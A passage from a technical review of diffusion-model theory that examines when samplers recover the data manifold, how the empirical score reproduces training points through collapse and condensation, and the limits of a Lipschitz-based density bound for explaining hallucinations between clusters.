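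Liao's result is easier to interpret in terms of the expected clean point. The error in the network's estimate of this point is the score error multiplied by t. If this error has a bound that shrinks to zero with the noise, every sample is a training point. A network can therefore generate something new only if its estimate keeps differing from the one given by the empirical score all the way down to zero noise, which is a much stronger requirement than an unbounded score error.

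The bound must hold along the sampler's own paths. A low training loss does not guarantee this, because the loss averages the error over noised training images, and a faulty sampler may leave the region those images occupy.

Neither Pidstrigach's theorem nor Novikov's condition indicates how close the samples are to the support at a given noise level. Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, supply a rate. They require the error to be less than half the length of the exact score, at every point and every noise level. The manifold must be compact, without boundary and twice continuously differentiable, and the density along it must lie between two positive constants. Then the random sampler's distance from the manifold is eventually at most about

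√( (D − k) · t · |log t| ).

This is the typical distance of noised data from the manifold, √(t(D − k)), times a slowly growing factor.

The proof tracks 1/p_t(x) along the sampler's path. As t goes to zero, this quantity goes to infinity at points off the manifold. With the exact score, its average over all paths from a given start stays constant, so the paths have zero probability of ending off the manifold. When the error is a fraction δ of the score, the proof instead uses a power of 1/p_t(x), with an exponent of at most 1 − 2δ, and shows that its average cannot rise. At δ = ½ this limit on the exponent reaches zero, and the argument no longer works.

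A finite training set is a manifold of dimension zero, so the theorem appears to cover the empirical score too. It does not cover the capped score in the one-point example, because the error of that score is a fraction ε/(t + ε) of the exact score. This fraction exceeds one half when t is below ε and approaches 1 as the noise goes to zero.

Alieva and colleagues describe their condition as allowing much larger errors than Pidstrigach's, which is true near zero noise, but neither condition implies the other. A constant error satisfies Novikov's condition but violates the relative bound wherever the exact score is zero, for example at the centre of the circle. It is also unclear whether trained networks meet the relative bound near zero noise, where it matters most. Min and colleagues found large relative errors there in a network trained on a point cloud.

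Girsanov's argument does not apply directly to real samplers, which take a limited number of steps. Alieva and colleagues prove a separate theorem for a sampler that multiplies t by a fixed factor α at each step. If the manifold is infinitely differentiable and the relative error is below 100%, the expected distance from the manifold shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Most of the proof deals with points that have several nearest points on the manifold, where the direction of the score changes abruptly. The sampler is unlikely to land very close to these points because each step adds fresh noise.

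The guaranteed convergence is fairly slow. If the noise variance halves at each step and the error is half the score, the bound falls by about 11% per step, or by a factor of about 300 over 50 steps. The bound also contains a constant that depends on the manifold and has no stated value. The theorem therefore shows that coarse steps do not prevent the sampler from reaching the manifold in the limit, but it does not guarantee that a sampler that stops after 50 steps will be close to it.

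The deterministic sampler needs a different argument because it has no random noise to reweight. In *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?*, Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025) study how a very small error in the score or drift changes the output of deterministic and random samplers, including those that take steps of finite size. They find that, to first order, the density changes only where it was already positive. In their plots of two crescent-shaped clusters, even large errors moved samples mainly along the crescents.

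A first-order result of this kind does not rule out a shift in the support. Sliding an entire density sideways by a small amount moves its support, yet the first-order change in the density is zero everywhere outside the original support. The paper's condition on the sampler is more useful. It requires the directions in which small errors grow most by the end of sampling to run along the manifold. The paper proves that this condition can hold when the score attracts samples towards the data, and it can be checked numerically on a trained model.

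### The same support with different frequencies

For data on the circle, Pidstrigach shifted the starting noise to the right and added a constant downward push to the score. The samples stayed on the circle but were concentrated in its lower right part. When the training data was nine points on the circle, the same two changes produced samples only at those nine points, in unequal proportions.

The "circle" in the first of these experiments was a set of 256 evenly spaced points, about 0.025 apart. The plots blur each sample by roughly the same distance, so they cannot show whether the samples fill the circle or sit on the 256 points. Both experiments illustrate the same theorem, applied to finite sets of different sizes.

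In Liao's example, the training points are again −1 and 1, and each should receive half the samples. The sampler follows the score of a distribution that gives 1 a probability of ¾ for the first half of the time, then follows the correct score. The error never exceeds 0.52, yet about 56.5% of the samples end at 1.

Score errors easily distort frequencies because frequencies depend on the small tangential part of the score. Near zero noise, an error of a few per cent of the score's total length can be much larger than that part and still be far below the 50% that Alieva and colleagues allow.

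Equivalence guarantees that every region with positive probability under the data also has positive probability under the model, but that probability may be negligible. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the constant error, every training image remained possible in theory, but the sampler produced white images. Similarly, a model of faces could generate only realistic faces but almost never generate those of a particular group.

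## The exact minimiser of the training loss returns the training set

The empirical score minimises the training loss exactly, and Pidstrigach's support theorem implies that a sampler that follows it to zero noise ends on training points. The formula for the empirical score shows how the sampler reaches a training point, when it settles on a particular one, and what it generates if it stops sooner.

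### A weighted pull towards the training points

Call the training points x₁ to x_N. Noise could have carried any of them to a given noisy point x, so the training loss compares the network's output at x with all N arrows (xᵢ − x)/t. Each arrow counts in proportion to the probability density of the noise that carries xᵢ to x. The best output is the weighted mean of the arrows:

empirical score at x = Σ wᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − x)/t,

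where

wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2t) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/2t).

The weights form a softmax, so they add up to 1. Each wᵢ(x) is the probability that x came from xᵢ, so the expected clean point is a weighted average of the training points. A network that could represent any function would learn exactly this formula, because it could minimise the loss separately at every position and noise level.

Suppose there are two training points at distance 1, t = 0.01, and a noisy sample lies between them, 0.4 from one and 0.6 from the other. The ratio of the weights is

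exp((0.6² − 0.4²)/0.02) = e¹⁰,

or about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the nearer point. The expected clean point is then only 0.00005 from that training point. At t = 0.1 the ratio is just e, or about 2.7, and the expected clean point lies 27% of the way from the nearer point to the farther one. Halving t squares the ratio, so at low noise the empirical score sends almost every sample to its nearest training point. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes this as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval.

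The exceptions are samples almost equally far from two training points. Halfway between the example's two points, the pulls cancel and the score is zero. At t = 0.01, moving the sample 0.02 towards one point raises that point's weight to 88% and the score's length to 36. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out this sensitivity and adds that neural networks tend to learn a smoother function.

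### Training points plus blur

The empirical score is the exact score of a data distribution that consists of the N training points. A sampler that follows it down to noise variance t therefore generates samples with the density

(1/N) · Σ (Gaussian bump of variance t centred on xᵢ).

We can draw from the same density without a diffusion model by picking a training point at random and adding Gaussian noise of variance t to every coordinate. This density is a kernel density estimate.

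Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, prove that a sampler using the empirical score still generates this distribution, up to a small error, when it starts from a plain Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, both this sampler and the direct recipe produced images that looked like training images with a little noise added.

Li, Chen and Li also prove that the empirical score is very accurate on average when the training set is large enough. The exact score is a weighted average over all possible clean points, and the empirical score replaces it with a weighted average over the N training points. In a test with two-dimensional Gaussian data, the average squared error fell roughly as 1/N. Standard theorems then guarantee that the sampler's output is close in total variation to the true data distribution with a little noise added. Li, Chen and Li conclude that these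 theorems are not enough to show that a generative model is good, since a model can meet their conditions and still only produce blurred copies of its training data.

However, the guarantee and the visible copying occur under different conditions. When the total variation distance is small, the bumps around different training points must overlap heavily. A single sample is then almost indistinguishable from a new data point with the same amount of noise. The sampler still made it by copying a training point, but no test on that one sample could reliably detect the copying, even with access to the whole training set.

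The visible copies on CIFAR-10 come from much narrower bumps and from far too few training points for the guarantee to apply. For isotropic Gaussian data in 3,072 dimensions and a stopping time of 0.01 (a noise variance of about 0.02), the theorem's sufficient number of training points contains a factor of about 10²⁶¹³. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training points. The theorem gives only a sufficient number, so the true requirement may be far smaller. The result does show that an accurate score down to some noise level does not guarantee anything about sampling below that level, where the empirical score leads back to the training set.

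### Most of the blur points off the manifold

The noise in a kernel density estimate is equally strong in every direction, but new data points differ from training points only along the manifold. In the earlier example of eight training points equally spaced on the unit circle, the density halfway between two neighbours at t = 0.01 is only about 0.1% of the density at a training point, so almost no samples fall in the gaps. At t = 0.04 this figure rises to 30%, but about 80% of the samples lie more than 0.05 from the circle.

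For images the imbalance is much worse. If D = 3,072 and k = 30, only about 1% of the squared length of the noise lies along the manifold, so the noise moves an image about 10 times as far off the manifold as along it. A kernel density estimate generates samples by adding this noise to training images, so samples that are far from every training image are also far from the manifold.

With the empirical score at low noise, a final denoising step turns samples that differ slightly from the training data into clean copies. The expected clean point is almost exactly the nearest training point, so the step removes the displacement this noise caused, both along the manifold and off it. With the exact score of the true data distribution, the step would keep most of the displacement along the manifold and produce a new point.

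### When the pull locks onto one point

At high noise, many training points share the weight, and the empirical score is close to the exact one. To find where this ends, take a flat manifold on which the data are Gaussian with variance v in each of the k directions. Add noise to a training point x₁ to get x, and compare the weight of x₁ with the combined weight of all the other training points. The distance from x to the manifold is the same for every training point, so it cancels out of the weights, and only the k tangential directions matter. The comparison is approximately

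(weight of the others) / (weight of x₁) ≈ N · (1 + v/t)^(−k/2).

More training points mean more competition for x₁, while lower noise or a higher dimension makes each competitor weaker. The two sides balance at

t_c = v / (N^(2/k) − 1).

Researchers call t_c the collapse time, since noise variance grows with time in these models. Below t_c, the training point that x came from has more weight than all the others combined, and the sampler moves towards that point.

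*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) derived the collapse time for data that fill all D dimensions. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues, 2025) and *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (George, Veiga and Macris, 2025) independently extended it to manifolds. George and colleagues state their result for the variance-preserving process. For a flat manifold, it is equivalent to the formula above with v = 1.

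The table applies the formula with v = 1. Its last row treats the data as if they filled the whole space of small colour images.

| Manifold dimension k | t_c with 50,000 training points | Training points needed for t_c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00002 | about 100 |
| 10 | 0.13 | about 10¹⁰ |
| 30 | 0.95 | about 10³⁰ |
| 3,072 | 141 | about 10³⁰⁷⁹ |

The number of training points needed to delay collapse grows exponentially with the manifold dimension k instead of the ambient dimension D. This is far fewer points than data without a manifold would need, but at k = 30, no realistic training set is large enough to keep the empirical score from copying. Even at k = 10, halving the collapse time t_c from 0.13 requires about 24 times as many training points.

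Achilli and colleagues write the formula in terms of the ratio k/D. They fix the average variance of each of the D coordinates at σ², so the variance in each of the k manifold directions is v = σ²D/k. Lowering the ratio increases this variance, which on its own would raise the collapse time t_c, but N^(2/k) grows faster than D/k as k falls, so t_c still falls. If (log N)/D stays fixed while k/D goes to zero, t_c also goes to zero.

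These results assume that the sampler uses the exact empirical score, without a neural network. They also assume a random manifold. Each data point starts as k independent Gaussian numbers, which a random D × k matrix maps into the full space. In the curved version, a fixed function such as tanh then transforms each coordinate. The analysis takes N, D and k to infinity while keeping (log N)/D and k/D fixed. For curved manifolds, Achilli and colleagues use the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from physics, and solve the resulting equations numerically. The tanh version showed the same exponential dependence on (log N)/k as the flat one.

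The transition is sharp in the infinite limit but gradual with k = 10 and 50,000 training points. By the approximate ratio above, the other training points together outweigh x₁ by about 200 to 1 at t = 0.5, and x₁ outweighs them by about 80 to 1 at t = 0.05.

### Condensation

The argument behind the collapse time comes from the random energy model, which Derrida introduced in 1981 as a simple model of glass. The model has a huge number of states with random energies. At high temperatures the probability spreads over exponentially many states, and below a critical temperature it concentrates on a few of the lowest-energy ones. Physicists call this change condensation. In a diffusion model, the training points are the states, their squared distances from the sample are the energies, and the noise variance is the temperature.

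Achilli and colleagues prove that, for noised training points, condensation happens at the collapse time t_c. Above t_c, so many training points contribute to the weighted average that the particular training set hardly matters, and the empirical density matches the true noised density to leading order. Copying therefore happens in the last stretch of sampling, below t_c.

Biroli and colleagues also give a geometric version of the argument. At low noise, the noised training points occupy N separate shells, while the true noised data occupy a larger region. The shells grow as the noise increases, and at t_c their total volume equals that of the region. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) proves the corresponding identity, which Biroli and colleagues had conjectured, and shows that it needs changing when the denoiser receives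 a nonlinear or random transformation of the noisy image.

Training points begin to attract samples before the collapse time, at a higher noise level that Achilli and colleagues call the onset time. With k = 10, v = 1 and 50,000 training points, their formula puts the onset at t = 0.32, compared with 0.13 for collapse. Between these two times, a sample very close to a training point would move towards it, but a typical sample is too far away.

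*The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) points out that the weight can condense onto a few training points without collapsing onto one. For a noised training point, the point it came from takes nearly all the weight just below t_c. At an arbitrary position in space, which has no such original point, the effective number of training points that share the weight in the infinite limit is 1/(1 − t/t_c), where t_c now depends on the position. That number is ten at t = 0.9 t_c and two at t = 0.5 t_c.

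In 2024, Biroli and colleagues tested the collapse time on networks trained on real images. They used only 200 scene images from LSUN and 2,000 images from ImageNet, because with more images the network could not reproduce the sharp empirical score at low noise. They stopped sampling partway, duplicated the unfinished image, and completed the two copies with different random noise. If both copies ended on the same training image, the outcome was already fixed when the image was duplicated. They also recorded when the training image nearest to the sample last changed. The two measurements agreed with each other and with the collapse time predicted from the data's entropy.

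Sampling with the empirical score still reproduces training images when the image collection is larger. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) notes that sampling settles on one training image very early, because training images usually lie far apart. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that a kernel density estimate approximates the data well where training points are dense, but consists mostly of separate bumps around individual points where they are sparse. Sampling should therefore settle earlier, at a higher noise level, on an unusual image with no close neighbours than on a common one.

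### The best place to stop, by one measure

Achilli and colleagues also looked for the noise level t at which the blurred training set best matches the data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution to the blurred training set. For data exactly on a manifold this divergence is infinite, but the infinite part does not depend on t, so they minimised the rest. The optimal noise level, t_g, was always below the collapse time, so the sampler reaches it only after its path has collapsed onto a training point.

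To see why, consider a new data point whose nearest training point is at distance r. At low noise, only the nearest bump contributes noticeably to the density there, and the log-density is

−r²/(2t) − (D/2) · log t + constant.

It is highest at t = r²/D, where the typical length of the noise, √(tD), equals r. Noise at this level typically moves a copy as far as the nearest new data point, but in a random direction, which almost never points towards that data point.

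With k = 10, v = 1 and 50,000 training points, a new data point is typically about 1.25 from its nearest training point. If D = 3,072, the optimum is near t = 0.0005, less than a hundredth of the collapse time. At that time, the noise moves a copy by about 1.25 in total but only 0.07 along the manifold. By this measure, the best output is a training image with faint noise on it. The divergence is lower when the model gives new data points some density, even if its own samples are almost never new data points.

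Achilli and colleagues are more optimistic because they find that t_g goes to zero faster than t_c as k/D goes to zero. They conclude that a model with the empirical score can generalise well on highly structured data if sampling stops close to t = 0. In their limit, log N becomes much larger than k, so the training points fill the manifold so densely that every new data point is very close to one of them. Sampling 50,000 points on a circle achieves this density, with neighbours about 0.0001 apart, but the same number of points on a manifold of dimension 10 does not.

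They also consider stopping sampling before collapse, so that samples do not converge to single training points. The samples will be close to the manifold by then only if collapse happens at a low noise level. If the acceptable noise variance is a small fraction ε of v, the training set needs about ε^(−k/2) points. With ε = 0.01 and k = 10, this is 10¹⁰.

### Losing directions one at a time

So far, every direction along the manifold has had the same variance, but real data vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Losing dimensions*, Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes memorisation proceed direction by direction, starting with those in which the data vary most.

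This order follows from the softmax weights. If the data have variance σ² in some direction, moving a sample by √t in that direction changes the logarithms of the weights by amounts with a standard deviation of σ/√t. At t = 0.1, this is 3.2 for a direction with variance 1 and 1.7 for one with variance 0.3. The move along the broader direction makes the weights more uneven, so a few training points hold most of the weight sooner. Many points still share the weight along the narrower direction, so the sampler can still move freely there.

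*Losing dimensions* detects memorisation by measuring how the score changes under small displacements in each direction. After a displacement off the manifold, the score points strongly back towards it, while a displacement along the manifold barely changes the score. The number of directions in which the score barely changes therefore estimates the manifold's dimension. Around a fully memorised training point, the score points strongly back to that point after a displacement in any direction, so the estimate is zero.

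The paper tests this on synthetic data with D = 30 and k = 7, where two directions have variance 1 and five have variance 0.3. As the noise fell, the estimated dimension started at 2, because only the two broad directions stood out from the noise. It then rose to the correct value of 7 and later fell to 5, when the two broad directions had frozen. The same sequence appeared in the theory, in the empirical score of 1,000 training points and in a network trained on 500 points. The theory is heuristic and covers only flat manifolds with Gaussian data, so the agreement with a trained network is useful support.

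The paper trained networks on subsets of five real-image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a collection of celebrity faces, and estimated the dimension at one very low noise level. The estimated dimension was stable for training sets of around 10,000 images, fell gradually between 10,000 and 1,000, and was close to zero for the smallest sets. At the intermediate sizes, many generated images looked foggy, though the faces did not. This experiment does not identify which directions are lost first, so the evidence for the order comes from the synthetic data.

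A partly memorised image keeps the broad features of a training image, but its finer details vary. Whether it counts as a copy or a new image depends on the distance or similarity threshold used.

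## A lower bound on density outside the data's support

Trained networks generally learn a smoother score than the empirical one. A smooth score changes slowly from place to place, so the density it describes cannot drop abruptly at the edge of the data. Bhosale and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on a model's density near the support, and argue from it that overly smooth scores cause hallucinations. The bound is correct and easy to prove, but it justifies only a much weaker claim.

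### Statement and proof

Let M be the support of the data, which the paper takes to be a union of separate manifolds, possibly of different dimensions. Let p be the density of the generated samples and s = ∇ log p its score. Choose a tube of some radius around M. The bound uses three numbers:

- C, the smallest value of p on M;
- S, the greatest length of s anywhere in the tube;
- L, the Lipschitz constant of s in the tube.

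Proposition 4.1 of the paper states that at every point x of the tube, at distance δ from M,

p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2).

For the proof, let y be a point of M nearest to x. One exists because M is compact, and if there are several, any of them will do. The straight segment from y to x has length δ and lies entirely in the tube. Since the score is the gradient of log p, integrating it along the segment gives the change in log-density. Splitting off the score at y leaves

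log p(x) = log p(y) + s(y)·(x − y) + R,

where R collects the changes in the score along the way:

R = ∫₀¹ [s(y + u(x − y)) − s(y)]·(x − y) du.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at least minus the product of their lengths, so the middle term is at least −Sδ. At a fraction u of the way along the segment, the score differs from s(y) by at most Luδ, so R is at least −∫ Luδ² du = −Lδ²/2. Since p(y) is at least C, log p(y) is at least log C. Adding the three bounds and exponentiating gives the proposition.

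The argument holds for any compact set M, not only the support of the data. M could be the set of training points, or a few points where there is no data. The proposition is a general fact about smooth positive densities, and it depends on the data only through C, S and L.

### A test on a flat manifold

We can test the bound on the flat manifold with 100 normal directions and t = 0.01, because its noised density has an exact formula. Suppose the data are spread evenly along the manifold and the sampler follows the exact score. At distance 1, the density is e^(−50) times its value on the manifold. The score at distance δ has length δ/t, so L and S both equal 100 in a tube of radius 1. The proposition then guarantees only C · e^(−150), which is too low by a factor of about 3 × 10⁴³.

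Part of this loss is unnecessary, because S already bounds the score along the whole segment. Integrating that bound directly gives p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ), or C · e^(−100) here. This result is stronger than the proposition and does not involve the Lipschitz constant L, so the proposition as stated does not show that L matters.

L becomes useful if we replace S with the length of the score at y. The proof allows this because the middle term contains only s(y). On the flat manifold, s(y) is zero because the density peaks there, so the bound becomes C · exp(−Lδ²/2) = C · e^(−50), which is the exact value.

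The sharper bound also works well close to a curved manifold. For uniform data on the unit circle at t = 0.01, the score on the circle has length about 0.5. At the point (1.2, 0), both the sharper bound and the true density are about 0.12 times the density at (1, 0), while the original proposition gives 0.002. The sharper bound is not useful farther from the circle. The score changes very quickly around the centre, where L reaches about 4,900. Relative to the density on the circle, the bound for a tube that includes the centre is therefore only about e^(−2450), while the true density at the centre is about e^(−47).

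As t goes to zero, the guarantee vanishes. On the flat manifold, with the tube no wider than it needs to be, S = δ/t and L = 1/t, so the proposition becomes

p(x) ≥ C · exp(−3δ²/(2t)).

C grows as a power of 1/t as the noise shrinks, but the exponential factor falls faster than C grows. With a data density of 1 along the manifold, reducing t from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the guaranteed density at distance 1 from about 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁵⁴¹. The true density falls from 10³⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰⁷. The guaranteed density must approach zero as t does, because an exact sampler that runs to zero noise ends on the manifold.

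### A lower guarantee is not a lower probability

Bhosale and colleagues conclude that a low L forces probability off the manifold and that raising L reduces how much ends up there. The sharper bound partly supports the first claim, at least for density. If the score is zero at y, the density at distance δ can be at most a fraction η of C only if L is at least 2 log(1/η)/δ². For example, a billionfold drop in density within a distance of 0.1 requires an L of at least about 4,100.

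The second claim does not follow. Raising L reduces the lower bound, but the density can be anywhere above that bound. In the flat example, multiplying the density by exp(0.01 · cos(1000δ)) and rescaling it to integrate to 1 raises L from 100 to about 10,000 but changes the probability of every region by at most about 2%.

A large L is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a sharp drop in density. In the paper's experiments, hallucinations rose again when the training penalty on smooth scores was too strong, which Bhosale and colleagues attribute to the penalty outweighing the ordinary loss.

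The bound is also on density at a point, while a hallucination rate is the probability of a region. In the flat example, integrating the bound over the whole tube of radius 1 guarantees a probability of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁵, although about half of the samples lie in that tube. The bound decreases with distance from the manifold, but in this example the probability per unit of distance rises almost all the way to distance 1, contrary to the paper's remark that hallucination probability diminishes with distance.

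Trained models can assign high density to unrealistic images that ordinary samplers practically never return. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, steered samplers towards images with high model density and got blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, none of the ordinary samples they compared had a higher density than its steered counterpart. With a model of faces, blurring a test image always raised its density.

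Some theorems about other generators avoid this problem by using probability from the start. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022) shows that when a network turns Gaussian noise into a sample in a single pass, the less probability it puts between separate clusters, the larger its Lipschitz constant must be. *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (2026) proves a related bound that does not depend on the dimension of the noise or the data. These results concern the steepness of the map from noise to samples, not that of the score. They too give only necessary conditions, so a steep network may still put plenty of probability between clusters.

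### Copies satisfy the same bound

For data on the unit circle, with sampling ended at t = 0.01, the proposition applies both to a model that follows the true score and to one that follows the empirical score of eight evenly spaced training points. The first generates new points on the circle with a little noise added, and the second generates copies of the training points with the same amount of noise.

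By symmetry, the distance that noise moves a clean point off the circle has the same distribution wherever the point started. The two models therefore put exactly the same probability beyond any given distance from the circle. Even if we knew the probability off the manifold exactly, we could not use it to distinguish the model that copies from the one that generalises.

The guarantee is misleadingly lower for the model that copies, which puts just as much probability off the circle as the model that generalises. Two differences lower it. In a tube of radius 0.2, L is about 1,360 for the copying model, whose score reverses direction between neighbouring training points, and about 100 for the model that generalises. C is about 320 times smaller for the copying model because its density is low in the gaps between those points. A training method that only raised L could therefore reach its target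 by making the model memorise.

### Assumptions about the sampler and the score

The paper's proof that p is positive everywhere relies on Gaussian noise in every denoising step, including the last. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) points out that the sampler in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which many later systems build on, adds no noise in its last step. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same procedure, with 1,000 steps as the standard choice.

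That last step returns the network's estimate of the expected clean point. With an exact score, this point is an average of data points. If the manifold is flat, the average lies exactly on it, so the samples have no density in the surrounding space. For data on a circle, the average can never lie outside the circle, so the density there is zero at every distance and the proposition's conclusion is false. A trained network's estimates need not stay within these limits, but then positive density is an extra assumption. Adding a little noise to the finished samples would restore positive density, but the bound would then depend on the added noise.

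The assumption that the score is Lipschitz also fails in the limit of zero noise, because L grows at least as fast as 1/t for data on a manifold. Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge that such singularities may arise, and avoid them in training by applying their penalty only at positive noise levels. This does not make the density of the final samples smooth. *Convergence of denoising diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (2022) similarly notes that earlier convergence proofs implicitly assumed a score that does not explode near zero noise, which excludes data on a manifold.

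In *Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2023) study how fast a network's noise prediction changes with time when its spatial input is fixed. They show that under common noise schedules this rate often becomes infinite near zero noise. Their result does not help here because L measures changes in space. For example, when the clean data follow a standard Gaussian and the process is variance-preserving, the rate in time still becomes infinite, but the score is −x at every noise level, so L is always 1.

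A large L can also come from errors in the network. The exact score's slope in any direction is never below −1/t, because averaging over possible clean points can only raise it from that value. Niemann, Martínez Muñoz and Suárez Gonzalez (2026), in *An Analysis of Regularization and Fokker–Planck Residuals in Diffusion Models*, plotted the slopes with respect to individual pixels for a network trained on handwritten digits. Most were close to −1/t, but some were more than ten times as steep. Unless the estimation method produced these outliers, they are errors that raise L without making the score more accurate.

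The constant C is another difficulty. It is the smallest density anywhere on the support, and nobody knows the exact support of a set of real images. C can also be extremely small, and one badly covered part of the manifold is enough to make the guarantee useless everywhere else. In the earlier example, there are 50,000 training points on a manifold of dimension 10. If a model generates copies of them with noise of variance 0.01, its density at a typical new data point is only about 10⁻³⁴ times its density at a training point, and C is smaller still.

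The proof also works if we replace C with p(y), the density at the nearest point of M. This local version is stronger, and it is easier to test because we can compute the deterministic sampler's density at any given image.

### The network's output is not the score of its samples

In the proposition, s is the score of the final samples, meaning the gradient of their log-density. In practice, researchers can change only the network's output, which *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* describes as "a learned gradient of the data density". The proposed training method acts on an estimate of that output's slope. The network's output agrees with s if the network is exact. Otherwise, the sampler accumulates errors from all the higher noise levels, and the score of its samples generally differs from the network's output.

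Suppose the data consist of a single point at the origin of a line and the network outputs −0.9x/t, which is 90% of the exact score. The samplers start at noise variance T = 100 and stop at t = 0.01, where the network's output has Lipschitz constant 90.

The random sampler shrinks a displacement made at noise level s by a factor of (t/s)^0.9. Its random pushes add up to a variance of about t/0.8 = 1.25t, so the log-density of its samples has Lipschitz constant 80. The deterministic sampler only shrinks the starting position, by a factor of (t/T)^0.45. Its samples have variance t · (T/t)^0.1, or about 2.5t, so their log-density has Lipschitz constant 40. For the same network, L is therefore 90 for the network's own output, 80 for the random sampler and 40 for the deterministic one.

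This example supports the intuition behind the proposition. In 100 normal directions, the same error would raise the typical distance from the manifold from 1 to 1.12 with random sampling and to 1.58 with deterministic sampling. A weaker pull leaves samples farther away, but the result here depends on the direction and strength of the pull and on the sampler.

The mismatch is normal. Karczewski and colleagues explain that for the usual noising processes, the network's output can match the score of the random sampler's distribution at every noise level only if that distribution is always Gaussian, a result they credit to Lu and colleagues (2022). The learned field also need not be a gradient. *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows that certain non-gradient errors can be arbitrarily large without changing the distribution of samples.

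In *Consistent Sampling and Simulation*, Plainer, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on a mixture of two Gaussians. Its samples recovered both clusters, but the log-density they read from the network at zero noise had a third peak where the data had none. Anyone who judged the model by that density would expect hallucinations that the sampler did not produce. *Spatiotemporal Energy Consistency Enables Reliable Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics from Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same mismatch as a problem for molecular simulation, where researchers use the learned score as a physical force.

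Plainer and colleagues connect it to violations of the Fokker–Planck equation, which determines how the density changes with the noise level. Like Niemann and colleagues, they report that these violations are worst at low noise, where the network must match the score of the samples for the proposition to apply.

### What an upper bound would need

L limits how quickly the score can change, but a bound from above needs a minimum pull back towards the support. Suppose that at every distance r along the segment from y to x, the score's component towards y is at least m · r, for some positive m. Integrating this pull gives

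p(x) ≤ p(y) · exp(−mδ²/2).

On a flat manifold with an exact score, m = 1/t and the bound holds with equality. The ripple in the earlier example raises L a hundredfold without strengthening the pull, so it hardly affects the probability off the manifold.

To bound probability, we must also account for volume. If the condition holds at every distance from a flat manifold, samples tend to lie no farther from it than Gaussian noise of variance 1/m would place them, typically √((D − k)/m). With 100 normal directions and a pull of m = 10,000, a typical sample lies within about 0.1 of the manifold. The condition must also hold outside the tube, because a model could satisfy it near the manifold and still generate a separate cluster of samples far away.

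Alieva and colleagues prove that, for the exact score, the density of the noised data near a compact manifold lies between two constant multiples of the density at the same distance from data spread evenly on a flat manifold. For a learned score, they limit the error relative to the exact score. This condition also controls the pull toward the manifold, because an error smaller in magnitude than the exact score can weaken the pull but cannot reverse it.

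Khelifa and colleagues instead bound the error of the whole distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the samples from the noised data, using only the gradient part of the score error. By Pinsker's inequality, if this divergence is 0.02, the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any region differ by at most 0.1. If the noised data have 1% of their probability outside a tube, the model has at most 11% there.

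## Samples that fall between separate clusters of data

Many datasets consist of separate clusters. For example, if every drawing in a dataset contains either one square or two, no valid drawing lies in between. Trained diffusion models still generate samples in such gaps. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) called this failure "mode interpolation" and traced it to networks that learn too smooth a score. A mode is a peak of the data distribution.

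### Two clusters half a unit apart

Suppose the data on a line form two equally common Gaussian clusters, centred at −0.25 and 0.25, each with a standard deviation of σ = 0.035. Almost everywhere, the true score points towards the nearer cluster, and its length is the distance to that cluster's centre divided by σ². It must therefore change sign at the midpoint, and it is longest about 0.013 to either side. It goes from −191 to +191 over a distance of only 0.026. If a is half the distance between the centres, the slope of the score at the midpoint is

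a²/σ⁴ − 1/σ²,

or about 40,800. At the centre of each cluster, the slope is only −816.

The area under the score gives the change in log-density. From a cluster's centre to the midpoint, the score of that cluster alone forms a triangle with base 0.25 and height 204, so its log-density falls by 25.5. Suppose a network learns this score correctly for the first half of the way, but its learned score then returns linearly to zero at the midpoint. The learned score's triangle is half as high, so the log-density falls by only about 12.8. The density at the midpoint is then about 350,000 times that of a single true cluster, or about 170,000 times that of the true mixture, in which both clusters contribute.

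The network's steepest slope is now 816, one-fiftieth of the true maximum. The probability of a sample landing in the gap rises less than the density at the gap's midpoint does. If the gap starts six standard deviations from each centre, the true distribution puts about one sample in a billion there, and the smoothed distribution puts about 1.7 in a million.

This calculation treats the network's last score as the gradient of the log-density of its samples, which is generally not exact. The sampler also uses the score at higher noise levels, where the true score changes direction much more gradually between clusters. With added noise of variance 0.01, the true score's slope at the midpoint is about 407. A network's score can therefore be accurate for most of the sampling process and still be far too smooth at the end.

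### Gap samples from trained networks

In 2024, Aithal and colleagues trained a small network on 50,000 points from three Gaussian clusters centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then generated 100 million samples, enough to see very rare events, and found samples in both gaps between the clusters. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell in the wider gap. Training on more data also reduced the number of samples in the gaps.

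These networks must have been less accurate than the one in the example above. With clusters 1 apart and a standard deviation of 0.05, halving the fall in log-density would still put, on average, fewer than one out of every 100 million samples in each gap.

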